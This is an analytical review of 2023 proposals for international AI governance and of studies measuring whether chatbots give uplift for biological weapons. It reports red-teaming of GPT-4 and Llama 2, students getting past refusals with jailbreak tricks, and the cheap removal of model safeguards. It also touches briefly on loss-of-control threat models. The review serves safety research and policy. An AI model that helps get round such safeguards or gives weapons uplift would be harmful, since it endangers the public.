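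Much of the case made in the 2023 proposals was about future systems. They cited a 2022 survey in which 36% of AI researchers thought it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. The survey is a fair measure of researchers' concern, but it isn't evidence of what a terrorist could do with a chatbot. The proposals also pointed out that even determined and well-resourced terrorist groups often fail to cause extreme harm. This is a reason to fear that a capable AI assistant could help them succeed, but it is equally a reason to doubt that better information would be enough.

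### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out a detailed proposal for an International AI Organization that would certify whether each country's regulation of AI met minimum standards. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and might also stop selling those countries specialized chips. This would give governments whose companies sold goods abroad a strong reason to join.

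Existing bodies work in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, for example, sets standards for airlines, and states close their airspace to flights from countries that fall short. National regulators would deal directly with AI companies, so international inspectors would have fewer chances to learn trade secrets than under a system like the IAEA's. Trager and colleagues also suggested requiring each country to write the import ban into its own law. International enforcement usually fails because states do not act together, but here they would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

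One of the three groups began its account of the dangers with biased outputs, threats to privacy, opaque decisions and weak points in critical systems. It then turned to misuse, in the form of disinformation, cyberattacks and scams, and after that to the possibility of human extinction. It wrote that some of these risks were "present already", which is plainly true of bias and scams. For biological and chemical weapons, it cited the same drug-discovery experiment as the other two groups. It focused on public safety partly because states shared many interests in that area.

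Trager and colleagues also pointed out why dual use is a problem for any rule against misuse. A security company's search for weaknesses looks technically the same as an intruder's, so a regulator who examines only the model cannot tell them apart.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, seem to have worried most about stability, judging by the bodies they proposed. According to the review by Maas and Villalobos, they suggested a scientific panel, an arrangement between the United States and China, and a Geotechnology Stability Board. National regulators would work together on this board to keep rapid changes in AI from upsetting relations between states. The board could also prevent companies from escaping regulation by moving abroad, and block uploads of highly dangerous open-source models. The power to block uploads looks like a protection against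 misuse, since anyone can download an open-source model, but it was only one part of a broader plan.

### Proposals that started from AGI

OpenAI's post on superintelligence and the paper on extreme risks both came out in May. The most radical proposal of the year, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), followed five months later. It called for an international consortium to be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The consortium's member states would enforce a global moratorium on all other advanced AI development, but companies could continue to develop narrow AI.

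Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a consortium to prevent "misaligned, rogue, breakout, or runaway outcomes", which are all forms of loss of control. A moratorium on new systems would not stop people from misusing existing models. They set aside whether states would agree to the proposal, and offered the consortium as "one positive vision of the future".

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper on extinction risk from the same month, proposes the same consortium along with a global cap on computing power. The cap would apply to everyone else, so the consortium's researchers could study how to control powerful systems without racing a competitor. They would have security clearances and work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Bostrom had imagined a similarly isolated joint project nine years earlier.

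A plan for a world monopoly on AGI appeared three months after the white paper by Ho and colleagues. This suggests that the whole field did not move from superintelligence to misuse during 2023, since we would then expect such proposals to have become rarer or milder as the year went on.

### How the proposals compare

| Proposal | When the harm would come | What would cause it | What the rules would govern |
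|---|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May | Soon, as developers push past current models | Misuse and misalignment equally | New frontier models, during training and after release |
| OpenAI's post on superintelligence, May | Conceivably within ten years | Mainly the system itself | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power, but not current systems |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | Possibly with the next generation of models | Mostly misuse, with loss of control as one of four examples | General-purpose models that could be dangerous, perhaps above 10<sup>26</sup> operations |
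| Ho and colleagues, July | Partly now, and more as access spreads | Misuse first, then accidents | Highly capable general-purpose systems |
| Trager and colleagues, August | Partly now, with possible catastrophe later | Bias and other failures, misuse, and competition that discourages caution | Countries' regulation of frontier models |
| Bremmer and Suleyman | Already under way | Instability from rapid change, and dangerous open-source models | States, companies and open-source uploads |
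| Hausenloy and colleagues, October | Once somebody builds advanced AI | The system itself | All advanced AI development outside one consortium |

The proposals differ most clearly in the column on causes. OpenAI's leaders and Hausenloy and colleagues built their proposals around danger from the AI system itself. Ho and colleagues and Anderljung and colleagues drew most of their examples of harm from misuse, though both groups also included danger from the system. Shevlane and colleagues declined to rank the two dangers.

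The proposals differ less than they seem to in what they would regulate. OpenAI's leaders, Anderljung and colleagues, and Hausenloy and colleagues all aimed their strictest measures at models more powerful than any then in use, and would have left most existing products alone. They disagreed about how soon such models would become dangerous and how much control the models would need.

### How large was the shift?

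Seven proposals are a small sample. Maas and Villalobos reviewed 49, but we cannot use their review to calculate what percentage put the same risks first, because it sorts proposals by what the new institution would do rather than by the harm it would prevent, and many of the proposals date from before 2023. They also found that most of the proposals were vague.

Many people who wanted new institutions in 2023 seem to have had other priorities. Rumman Chowdhury, who also co-wrote the white paper led by Ho, called for a global body on generative AI. AI companies would fund it, and it could order changes to their models or halt their use. Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues wanted a panel to study the social effects of search engines, social media and language models together. LAION, a group that promotes open-source AI, asked for a publicly overseen research center with at least 100,000 advanced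 chips. The center would have spread powerful models more widely. PauseAI, a campaign group, wanted an international agency to approve all training runs above a certain size.

Maas and Villalobos do not mention pathogens or hackers as the reason for any of these four. This is weak evidence that misuse was the leading concern of one group rather than of the whole field. Maas and Villalobos were summarizing institutional designs and might have left the reasons out.

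The type of institution proposed is a poor guide to what its supporters feared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) cites both the AGI consortium and the white paper by Ho and colleagues as examples of proposals for a joint international project focused on safety. But the consortium would have banned its competitors, while the white paper's AI Safety Project would have relied on companies to share their models.

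The four papers that discuss misuse at most length are not independent of each other. Lewis Ho helped write all of them, and Robert Trager and Markus Anderljung each worked on more than one. Three of the papers cite the same drug-discovery experiment when discussing chemical or biological weapons. Together, the papers represent something closer to one school of thought than to four separate groups of researchers who each examined the evidence and reached the same view. The school's members were well placed, working at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft, and at research centers in Oxford and Cambridge.

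This school drew on both earlier literatures. Brundage and Avin, who led the 2018 report on malicious use, each worked on two of the four papers. So did Allan Dafoe, who had written about policy for superintelligent AI with Bostrom in 2020. In part, the 2023 papers combined the dangers from the 2018 report with the kind of powerful institution that people who feared superintelligence or other global catastrophes had proposed.

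Within this school, the expected timing of the risks changed most. Castel and Castel had written about machines that might arrive by the end of the century. Ho and colleagues wrote about abilities that AI already had, and Anderljung and colleagues wrote about the models that companies would train next. The expected cause of harm changed less, because the proposals put misuse first but still included loss of control. They sought to govern the next frontier models rather than superintelligence, but generally not the chatbots that people were using.

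Elsewhere, the framing of risk changed little. People who feared extinction still wanted to restrict or monopolize AGI development, and those worried about discrimination and propaganda had never made superintelligence their starting point.

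## What evidence of biological misuse existed in 2023?

The proposals that put misuse first took their worst cases from biology and chemistry. By the end of 2023, researchers had shown that chatbots could give useful information about dangerous pathogens and that their safeguards were easy to get around. But they had not shown that a chatbot would help a beginner more than a search engine would. Most warnings of serious danger concerned models that companies expected to build in the next few years.

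### Toxic molecules from drug-discovery software

The 2022 experiment that three of the proposals cited began with an invitation to Spiez Convergence, a Swiss conference on new research that could threaten national security. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) reports that invited speakers often feel encouraged to consider how others could misuse their work. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins worked for Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, whose software proposed new drug molecules and normally penalized those it predicted would be toxic. They and their colleagues made it reward toxicity instead, and it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (2026), a review of AI in cancer research, recounts that these included known chemical weapons and new molecules predicted to be even more toxic.

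Nobody made or tested the new molecules, so their toxicity is only a prediction. The experiment showed how easily specialists could use a drug-design tool to search for toxic molecules instead. In *Scientific American*'s "AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons", Filippa Lentzos, one of Urbina's co-authors, said the research could be "a useful springboard for policy development". The 2023 proposals used it that way, though their rules were for general-purpose models.

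### OpenAI's tests of GPT-4

OpenAI published some of the first evidence about a general-purpose model in March 2023. The system card, the safety section of *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes how more than 50 outside experts looked for dangers in the model. Some of these red-teamers checked whether GPT-4 could help people obtain nuclear, radiological, biological or chemical weapons.

The red-teamers tried to answer a set of questions they had chosen, using both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines. They finished sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours and with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to find public but obscure information and make it understandable to non-experts, and it expected people without scientific training to benefit most.

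GPT-4 readily modified some harmful compounds that were already described online, and it could identify mutations that change how harmful a pathogen is. But the red-teamers couldn't get it to design new biochemical substances. Its answers were often vague, impractical or wrong, and longer answers tended to contain more errors. OpenAI wrote that access to GPT-4 alone would not be enough to make a weapon, since anyone trying would also need hard-to-get materials and equipment.

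This was the closest anyone had publicly come to measuring uplift by early 2023, but OpenAI gave few details. It did not report how many people made the comparison, how much time they saved on average, or how the results for biology differed from those for the other weapons. The red-teamers were also experts, so the hours they saved are weak evidence about beginners. A beginner might gain more, because the model explains unfamiliar ideas, or less, because beginners are worse at noticing its mistakes.

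OpenAI acknowledged that its choice of experts probably favored risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". The company tested whether its model could help with weapons partly because people in the field already worried about it, so some of the concern came before the finding and can't be explained by it.

### An hour in a classroom at MIT

The best-known evidence of 2023 came in June from an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in which non-scientists tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic.

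Students and instructors without graduate-level training in the sciences formed three groups of three or four people. Each group had one hour and one computer to use chatbots including GPT-4 (with a limit of 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models. Their task was to get the chatbots to guide them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

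Within an hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that specialists consider possible pandemic threats. They explained in general terms how scientists produce such viruses, pointed the three groups to published protocols, and suggested ways around a lack of laboratory skill and some existing controls. They gave most of this information freely. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks they found online, and the third met no refusals.

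Soice and colleagues judged that an expert would have recommended the same protocols, but the chatbots left out a requirement that makes one of the viruses even harder to produce. The students also ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to take them through a protocol, and nobody attempted any laboratory work.

The exercise had no control group that used only a search engine, so it couldn't show how much the chatbots added. The students could also search the web on their own devices during the hour. They had heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, so they probably knew more than most beginners about what to ask. Soice and colleagues based their account on what each group reported at the end, without detailed records of the conversations.

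They were open about most of these limits. In their methods section, they called the study a "qualitative classroom exercise" and contrasted it with a rigorous experiment. They also wrote that chatbots "cannot yet walk non-experts through the process of reliably causing new pandemics", but they attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which viruses could cause a pandemic, rather than to weaknesses in the chatbots.

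In their abstract they went much further, writing that the results suggested language models would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. An hour of questions can't support such a broad prediction. The exercise did not test whether people with no training can act on a chatbot's advice, which is the hardest part of the problem.

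Soice and colleagues published anyway because they found the results concerning enough to justify new safeguards. They estimated that releasing one of the viruses would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and was a tenth as deadly as it had been in the past. On that estimate, a chatbot that raised the probability of a release by one in a thousand would cause a thousand deaths on average. This is a good reason to take even a small increase seriously, but nobody had measured how large the increase was, or whether there was one.

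Soice and colleagues proposed broad safeguards. Outside specialists would evaluate every new model larger than GPT-3, a 2020 model, before the public could use it. Developers would remove the most dangerous publications from their training data, which Soice and colleagues thought would mean less than 1% of PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Companies that make DNA to order would have to screen all of it. This screening would be useful against a terrorist whether or not a chatbot had helped.

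### Chatbots and biological design tools

The same month, in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, Jonas Sandbrink (2023) distinguished two dangers that people were discussing together. Large language models could lower the barriers to misuse by making existing knowledge available to more people. Biological design tools, his term for systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents, would mainly help people who were already skilled, but could allow them to create something worse than any natural pathogen. The worst case would be a chatbot that helped beginners use the design tools.

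Sandbrink used a historical case to argue that a lack of information can be an obstacle to making biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried and failed to make them in the 1990s. One hypothesis is that its lead scientist, who had a doctorate in virology, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces. When Sandbrink tested ChatGPT in June 2023, it readily explained the steps that follow from this difference. However, a good textbook might have done the same, and Sandbrink noted that the cult had also failed for other reasons.

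The same scientist also failed at a laboratory procedure even though he had the written protocol. He lacked what researchers call tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people rarely write down or cannot easily put into words. Sandbrink thought future AI assistants might supply some of it, such as the small undocumented changes that make a protocol work, or an understanding that usually takes specialists from several fields. He doubted that they could help much with physical skills, such as handling a pipette.

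Sandbrink described the risks as "still largely speculative". He noted that the MIT exercise had no control group and called for studies comparing AI models with the internet.

His distinction also explains why AlphaFold was poor evidence for Ho and colleagues' case. A tool that helps a biologist study proteins may be of no use to a beginner. A chatbot could help a beginner make a pathogen without making that pathogen any more dangerous. Rules for the largest general-purpose models would also not cover many design tools, which universities and companies often release openly.

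Design tools have since become more capable and more common. In 2023 they could create only proteins with fairly simple functions. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) reports that by 2026 researchers had used biological models to generate new genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and reports that developers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Richard Moulange, a researcher interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* (2026), expected AI agents to soon run such tools for their users, which is close to the combination Sandbrink feared.

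### Anthropic's unpublished study

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the most specific warning of the summer but did not publish the research behind it. Its chief executive summarized the findings for a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.* (2023). Over six months, the company and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether language models could supply difficult steps in making a biological weapon, including knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. Amodei reported that the models could fill in some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He extrapolated from this result that there was a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing pieces within two or three years, unless developers put safeguards in place.

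Anthropic gave a little more detail in a post, *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety* (2023). Experts had spent more than 150 hours testing a model without the monitoring that the company applies to its public version. The model sometimes gave accurate and detailed information at an expert level. It did so infrequently in most of the areas they studied but more often in others, and larger models seemed more capable.

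Anthropic concluded in a post that a model without safeguards could help somebody misuse biology more than the internet alone would, but that this effect was "likely small today". At the end of the post, it listed comparing models with search engines among the experiments it wanted to run in future, so it seems to have relied on its experts' judgment of the effect rather than measuring it.

The forecast depended on how fast AI was improving. Amodei told the senators that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chip speed doubled every one or two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplying these rates, as he suggested, gives growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 30 to 8,000 times over two to three years.

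Even if these figures were right, they measured what goes into a model rather than what it can do, so they do not show how much a model would need to grow before it could supply the last missing step in making a weapon. Anthropic may have had better evidence, since it had built quantitative tests of its models' biological abilities, but it did not release the results.

Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, because a list of the steps a model could supply would also help a terrorist. Amodei offered senators a private briefing, and said that the officials and research institutes already briefed had all found the results "disquieting". Still, outsiders had to trust the company on both the findings and the forecast. Ho and colleagues published their white paper about two weeks before the hearing, so the testimony can't have prompted it, though some of them might have heard about the study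 privately.

### A model without safeguards

When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learns during training, anyone can run and alter the model. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, published in October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) tested what this would mean for biological misuse. Two of them, Emily Soice and Kevin Esvelt, had also worked on the MIT exercise.

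Gopal and colleagues recruited 17 people in the Boston area, ranging from people with no expertise to graduate students in synthetic biology. For one to three hours, the participants pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a virus that had caused a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that they thought had about a 95% chance of failing to spread today, though they cited only conversations with specialists for this figure. Participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published. One version still had Meta's safeguards, while other developers had trained the second to ignore them.

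Gopal and colleagues asked participants to state their evil intentions openly. They wanted to simulate a future model with reliable safeguards, and even an imperfect model from 2023 could recognize requests this explicit. The standard version almost always refused them, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. All but one of the participants found the altered version much more useful.

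Developers had spent only about $200 on removing the safeguards, while Gopal and colleagues estimated that training the same model from scratch would cost $3 million to $6 million in computing power. This is strong evidence that safeguards on a published model won't stop anyone determined to remove them. The comparison was between a model with safeguards and one without, so it did not require a control group with a search engine.

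The evidence of uplift was much weaker. No participant obtained all the information needed, though one came very close. Whenever participants missed something important, the researchers questioned the altered model themselves and found that it could supply the answer, but they already knew what to ask. They thought the model could take someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses", which a beginner usually can't do. The participants lost a lot of time to invented facts and citations.

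Gopal and colleagues also acknowledged that anyone with the right skills could work out several routes from scientific publications and online material. They argued that a chatbot still saves people searching and makes a difficult project seem feasible, so more people might attempt it. This is plausible, but they again had no group that used only the internet, so they could not show how large the effect was.

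They wrote that existing models were arguably not yet too dangerous to release, but that future models would be. To prepare, they recommended making developers liable for any catastrophe that results from publishing a model's weights or failing to keep them secure, and requiring developers to buy insurance. A model with no dangerous abilities would be cheap to insure, which would give companies a reason to test their models properly.

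### Following the citations

By November, US officials and AI companies were repeatedly citing bioweapons as a reason for caution about open-source AI, as Semafor (2023) reported. That month, in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn asked what the evidence was and checked one policy paper's citations on biological risk. That paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, including Markus Anderljung, 2023), had argued that some highly capable models would be too dangerous to release openly.

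1a3orn thought that a case against open models had to show, at least, that the models provide information people could not easily find elsewhere and that lacking this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. With nuclear weapons, for example, the main obstacle is getting refined uranium, so it makes more sense to control uranium than to censor physics textbooks.

None of the sources met both conditions. Some were only background, such as a study in which experts had given GPT-4 seventeen specialized chemistry tools. Sandbrink's article contained no experiment. 1a3orn considered Anthropic's statements the best of the evidence, but nobody outside the company could examine the data. The rest of the evidence came from the MIT exercise, which several of the other sources also cited.

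Writers sometimes made the exercise sound more conclusive than it was. 1a3orn quotes an overview by the Center for AI Safety that cites the exercise to support the claim that chatbots could provide step-by-step instructions for creating deadly pathogens. But Soice and colleagues had written that the students had no time to ask for such instructions, so the exercise did not test this claim.

1a3orn also overstated the case in places. He or she claimed that, apart from Anthropic's data, none of the research behind the policy paper could have found that open models were safe. But OpenAI's red-teamers had compared GPT-4 with search engines, and that comparison could have shown that GPT-4 offered no advantage. 1a3orn also presented the paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Readers pointed to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues said they were not claiming that existing models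 were too risky.

1a3orn made the most serious accusation, suggesting that Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI and biological risks, had either overlooked the missing control groups or paid for the conclusions it wanted. The foundation had funded Sandbrink, the study by Gopal and colleagues, and the think tank that published the policy paper. Readers objected that it had also funded research suggesting that AI was not an important contributor to biological risk. The shared funding is a reason not to treat the papers as fully independent confirmations, though it doesn't make their findings wrong.

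One of Gopal's co-authors, who posts on the forum LessWrong as "a g", accepted part of the criticism and agreed that the study "doesn't really answer" whether open models were worse than internet search. The team had considered a control group that used only Google but decided against it. They maintained that their main claim was about future models, and they revised the paper.

This reply defends the conclusion but makes the experiment less relevant to it. If the claim is that better models will be better tutors, what 17 people learned from Llama 2 hardly matters. 1a3orn also noted that one could have made the same argument against search engines, which also make information easier to find.

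### How much depended on extrapolation?

The best argument for extrapolation was that biology is dual-use. Anyone who expects AI to help scientists cure diseases should also expect it to help people who want to cause them, since much of the knowledge is the same. Gopal's co-author asked skeptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years, a bet few people would have taken even in 2023.

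But we can't infer from this argument how large the effect would be for a terrorist. A professional biologist has a laboratory, trained colleagues and a legal way to order materials. If these are what a terrorist lacks, a model could greatly speed up medical research and still make little difference to an attack. Skeptics who had worked in laboratories thought practical skill was the main barrier. Gopal's co-author, who had also worked in a laboratory, replied that newcomers mostly ask questions a chatbot could answer, such as how to check whether a procedure has worked.

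The evidence for the other assumptions was uneven. It was reasonable to expect models to make fewer mistakes, because GPT-4 had scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on one of OpenAI's internal tests of factual accuracy. The classroom exercise and the Llama 2 study both showed that safeguards could fail. But no published study had tested whether a beginner could do the laboratory work with a chatbot's help, and the danger to the public depended most on that assumption.

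In late 2023 it was therefore reasonable to support uplift studies, DNA screening and some caution about publishing the weights of much more capable models. But there was little reason to think that the chatbots then in use had made a biological attack much more likely. Anderljung and colleagues had distinguished existing models from future ones, but other writers ignored the difference when they cited the MIT exercise as proof of what ChatGPT could already do.

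The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. By then, Anthropic had run controlled trials that included a group with only the internet. In one small study from early 2025, novices with a model did somewhat better than those without one, but even the best plan from the novices with a model contained mistakes that would have made it fail.

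## What have controlled studies of biological misuse found since?

In January 2024, researchers began publishing the controlled comparisons that were missing in 2023. Models from 2023 made little measurable difference to plans for a biological attack. Models from 2025 helped beginners a great deal with biology questions on a computer, but helped much less in the laboratory, and possibly not at all. By 2026 Anthropic nevertheless judged that its best models could help someone make a known weapon, so its 2023 forecast was at least partly right.

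### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, which attempt the same task with the same time limit. Both groups can use the internet, but only one can also use a model. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be better or worse at the task. In the more careful studies, the graders don't know which group produced the results.

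Some difference between the groups will appear by luck, because one will happen to include more capable people. Researchers calculate a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if the model made no difference. They conventionally call a result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value doesn't show that the model was useless, since a small study can easily miss a real effect. A study's chance of detecting an effect of a given size is its statistical power.

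Researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a biological weapon, so participants in every study instead write a plan, answer questions, or carry out a laboratory procedure with harmless materials. Each of these tasks covers only part of what an attacker would have to do, and much of the disagreement about the results is over which part matters most.

### RAND's teams of pretend terrorists

The first study of this kind came from RAND, an American research organization. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, January 2024) describes an exercise in which teams of researchers played the part of terrorists with the help of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023.

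The study had 15 teams, or "cells", of three people. Twelve made up the main experiment, and each of these was meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe and a private military company preparing the ground for an invasion. In each scenario, one cell had only the internet, one had the internet and the first model, and one had the internet and the second model. The cells had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on it.

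Four biology experts then rated whether the biology in the plans would work, and four security experts rated whether the operation would, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Mouton and colleagues combined the two ratings into a viability score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of their product. A plan rated 2 for biology and 8 for operations therefore scores 4, while the ordinary average would be 5. Giving uneven plans a lower score makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work. One cell in the study got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, and its viability score was 2.37.

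The cells with a model averaged 3.30 and those without one averaged 3.52. The p-value was 0.64, so chance could easily explain the difference. No plan reached 7, the lowest rating that counted as satisfactory. The first model refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. The second answered more readily, but its users had to spend time checking its answers. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what these models could help with. They also pointed out that biological attacks are rare. A database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years includes only 36 with a biological weapon, and at least half of those killed nobody.

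The comparison group had only four cells, so the study could have detected only a large effect. A rough calculation from the published scores gives a margin of error of about one point either way, so the study would probably have missed an improvement of half a point in plans made with a model's help.

Two of the three extra cells had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models. Both had a model, yet they produced the worst and third-worst of the 15 plans. The third cell consisted of people skilled at getting around a model's safeguards. It scored highest, at 5.24, though only four experts rated its plan, without the group discussion that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. Its chat logs also showed that its knowledge of biology came mostly from diligent reading of scientific papers. A team's makeup seems to have mattered more than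 whether it had a model. But no inexperienced cell worked without a model, so the study can't show whether the models helped beginners, who were the main worry in 2023.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published the same month, reported a larger study. Its 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Participants worked alone on five written tasks, which covered the stages from choosing a biological agent to releasing it. Each task concerned a different agent, so that nobody would leave knowing how to make a complete weapon.

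GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25. It raised their completeness scores by 0.82 and 0.41. It saved neither group any time, although the experts who tested it before its release had sometimes finished hours sooner than with a search engine. The experts may have gained more because they knew what to ask, but OpenAI had also given them a special version that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the public version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its refusals.

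OpenAI described these differences as "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none was statistically significant. The second claim depended on its choice of statistical method. If researchers test 20 things that have no real effect, on average one will pass the 0.05 threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction makes such false positives less likely by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups of people, so correcting for all 50 combinations would have required a p-value below 0.001 for significance.

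Walsh (2024) explained in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics objected to this correction because the result would have been significant without it. OpenAI had said in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The same data therefore support "no significant uplift" or "significant uplift", depending on whether accuracy was the main question or one of many. Researchers normally settle this by naming their main question in advance. OpenAI also acknowledged that the usual methods are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in a safety test a missed danger may do more harm than a false alarm.

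Walsh's other criticisms apply whichever threshold is right. With more participants, the same difference in scores could have been significant in either study. OpenAI's markers gave no credit for later steps if a participant missed an early one, so somebody who made one early mistake could score about the same as somebody who knew nothing. RAND announced in a press release that language models "do not increase the risk" of an attack, but its researchers had studied only planning. A company that tests its own product also has a conflict of interest, though independent researchers often can't get a version without safeguards.

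These two studies are directly relevant to the 2023 proposals because they tested the models that existed when the proposals were written. With a control group, the MIT classroom exercise would probably have shown little or no benefit from using the models. This supports the distinction Anderljung and colleagues drew between existing and future models, and it counts against claims that ChatGPT was a present danger.

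### Better models and a new argument

By early 2025, AI models were much better at answering biology questions. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asked them troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The best model answered 43.8% of the test's questions correctly, compared with 22.1% for the experts, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*.

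Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, argued that the models of 2024 were already dangerous and that safety tests missed this because they wrongly assumed that making a weapon requires tacit knowledge. They cited a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011 without formal training in chemistry. They also questioned three models, including Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three could accurately guide somebody through producing live poliovirus from DNA that anyone can order. In December 2025, RAND, which had published the reassuring study of January 2024, published a version of this paper that concluded that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons.

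The Norwegian case is good evidence that a determined amateur can learn dangerous chemistry from written instructions. But he did it without a language model, which suggests that access to a model may not decide whether an amateur succeeds. Brent and McKelvey's conversations had the same weakness as the 2023 study of Llama 2 by Gopal and colleagues, because an expert who asks the questions can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Researchers have to test beginners to find out whether they can do the same.

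### Beginners at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 novices. ("In silico" means on a computer.) Jason Hausenloy, who had led the 2023 proposal for a world monopoly on AGI, was a co-author. The participants answered difficult questions from eight biology problem sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Participants with access to models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

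Zhang and colleagues found that beginners with a model were right just over 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those without one. That is about three and a half times as often, which is the largest uplift in any of these studies and far too large to be due to chance. The headline figure of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds, not of success rates. Without a model, the odds of a right answer were 5 to 95, or about 0.05. Multiplying these odds by 4.16 gives about 0.22, which corresponds to a success rate of around 18%, close to the reported rate.

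Beginners with a model beat experts on three of the four problem sets where a comparison was possible. On the virology test they scored 27.7%, while experts scored 22.2% and beginners without a model 5.1%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which somewhat favors the beginners in this comparison. Of the participants with models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

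Models did not help on one set of problems, about designing a virus. Participants without them scored slightly higher, at 58.2% against 53.4%. Only for this task, everyone had received the scientific paper containing the method. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the models' main advantage, which was finding the right source, although they also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If that explanation is right, much of the uplift elsewhere came from finding and combining published knowledge.

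### Beginners in a laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a procedure that took three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people who had OpenAI's o1 model succeeded, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. After a second attempt, the total with the model rose to four. The paper reports a total of three for the internet-only group, but its own counts add up to two.

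The pilot was too small to support much of a conclusion. If the model had no effect, a gap like the one at the first attempt would still appear about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck. The researchers' observations were more useful. An earlier version of ChatGPT, which could speak and process video, repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

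The largest laboratory study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, working alone and with harmless materials on tasks that together resemble the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them the goal of each task but not the method, and had them choose supplies from a list that included useless ones. Seventy-seven participants could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous requests switched off.

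Hong and colleagues decided in advance that their main measure would be how many participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.759).

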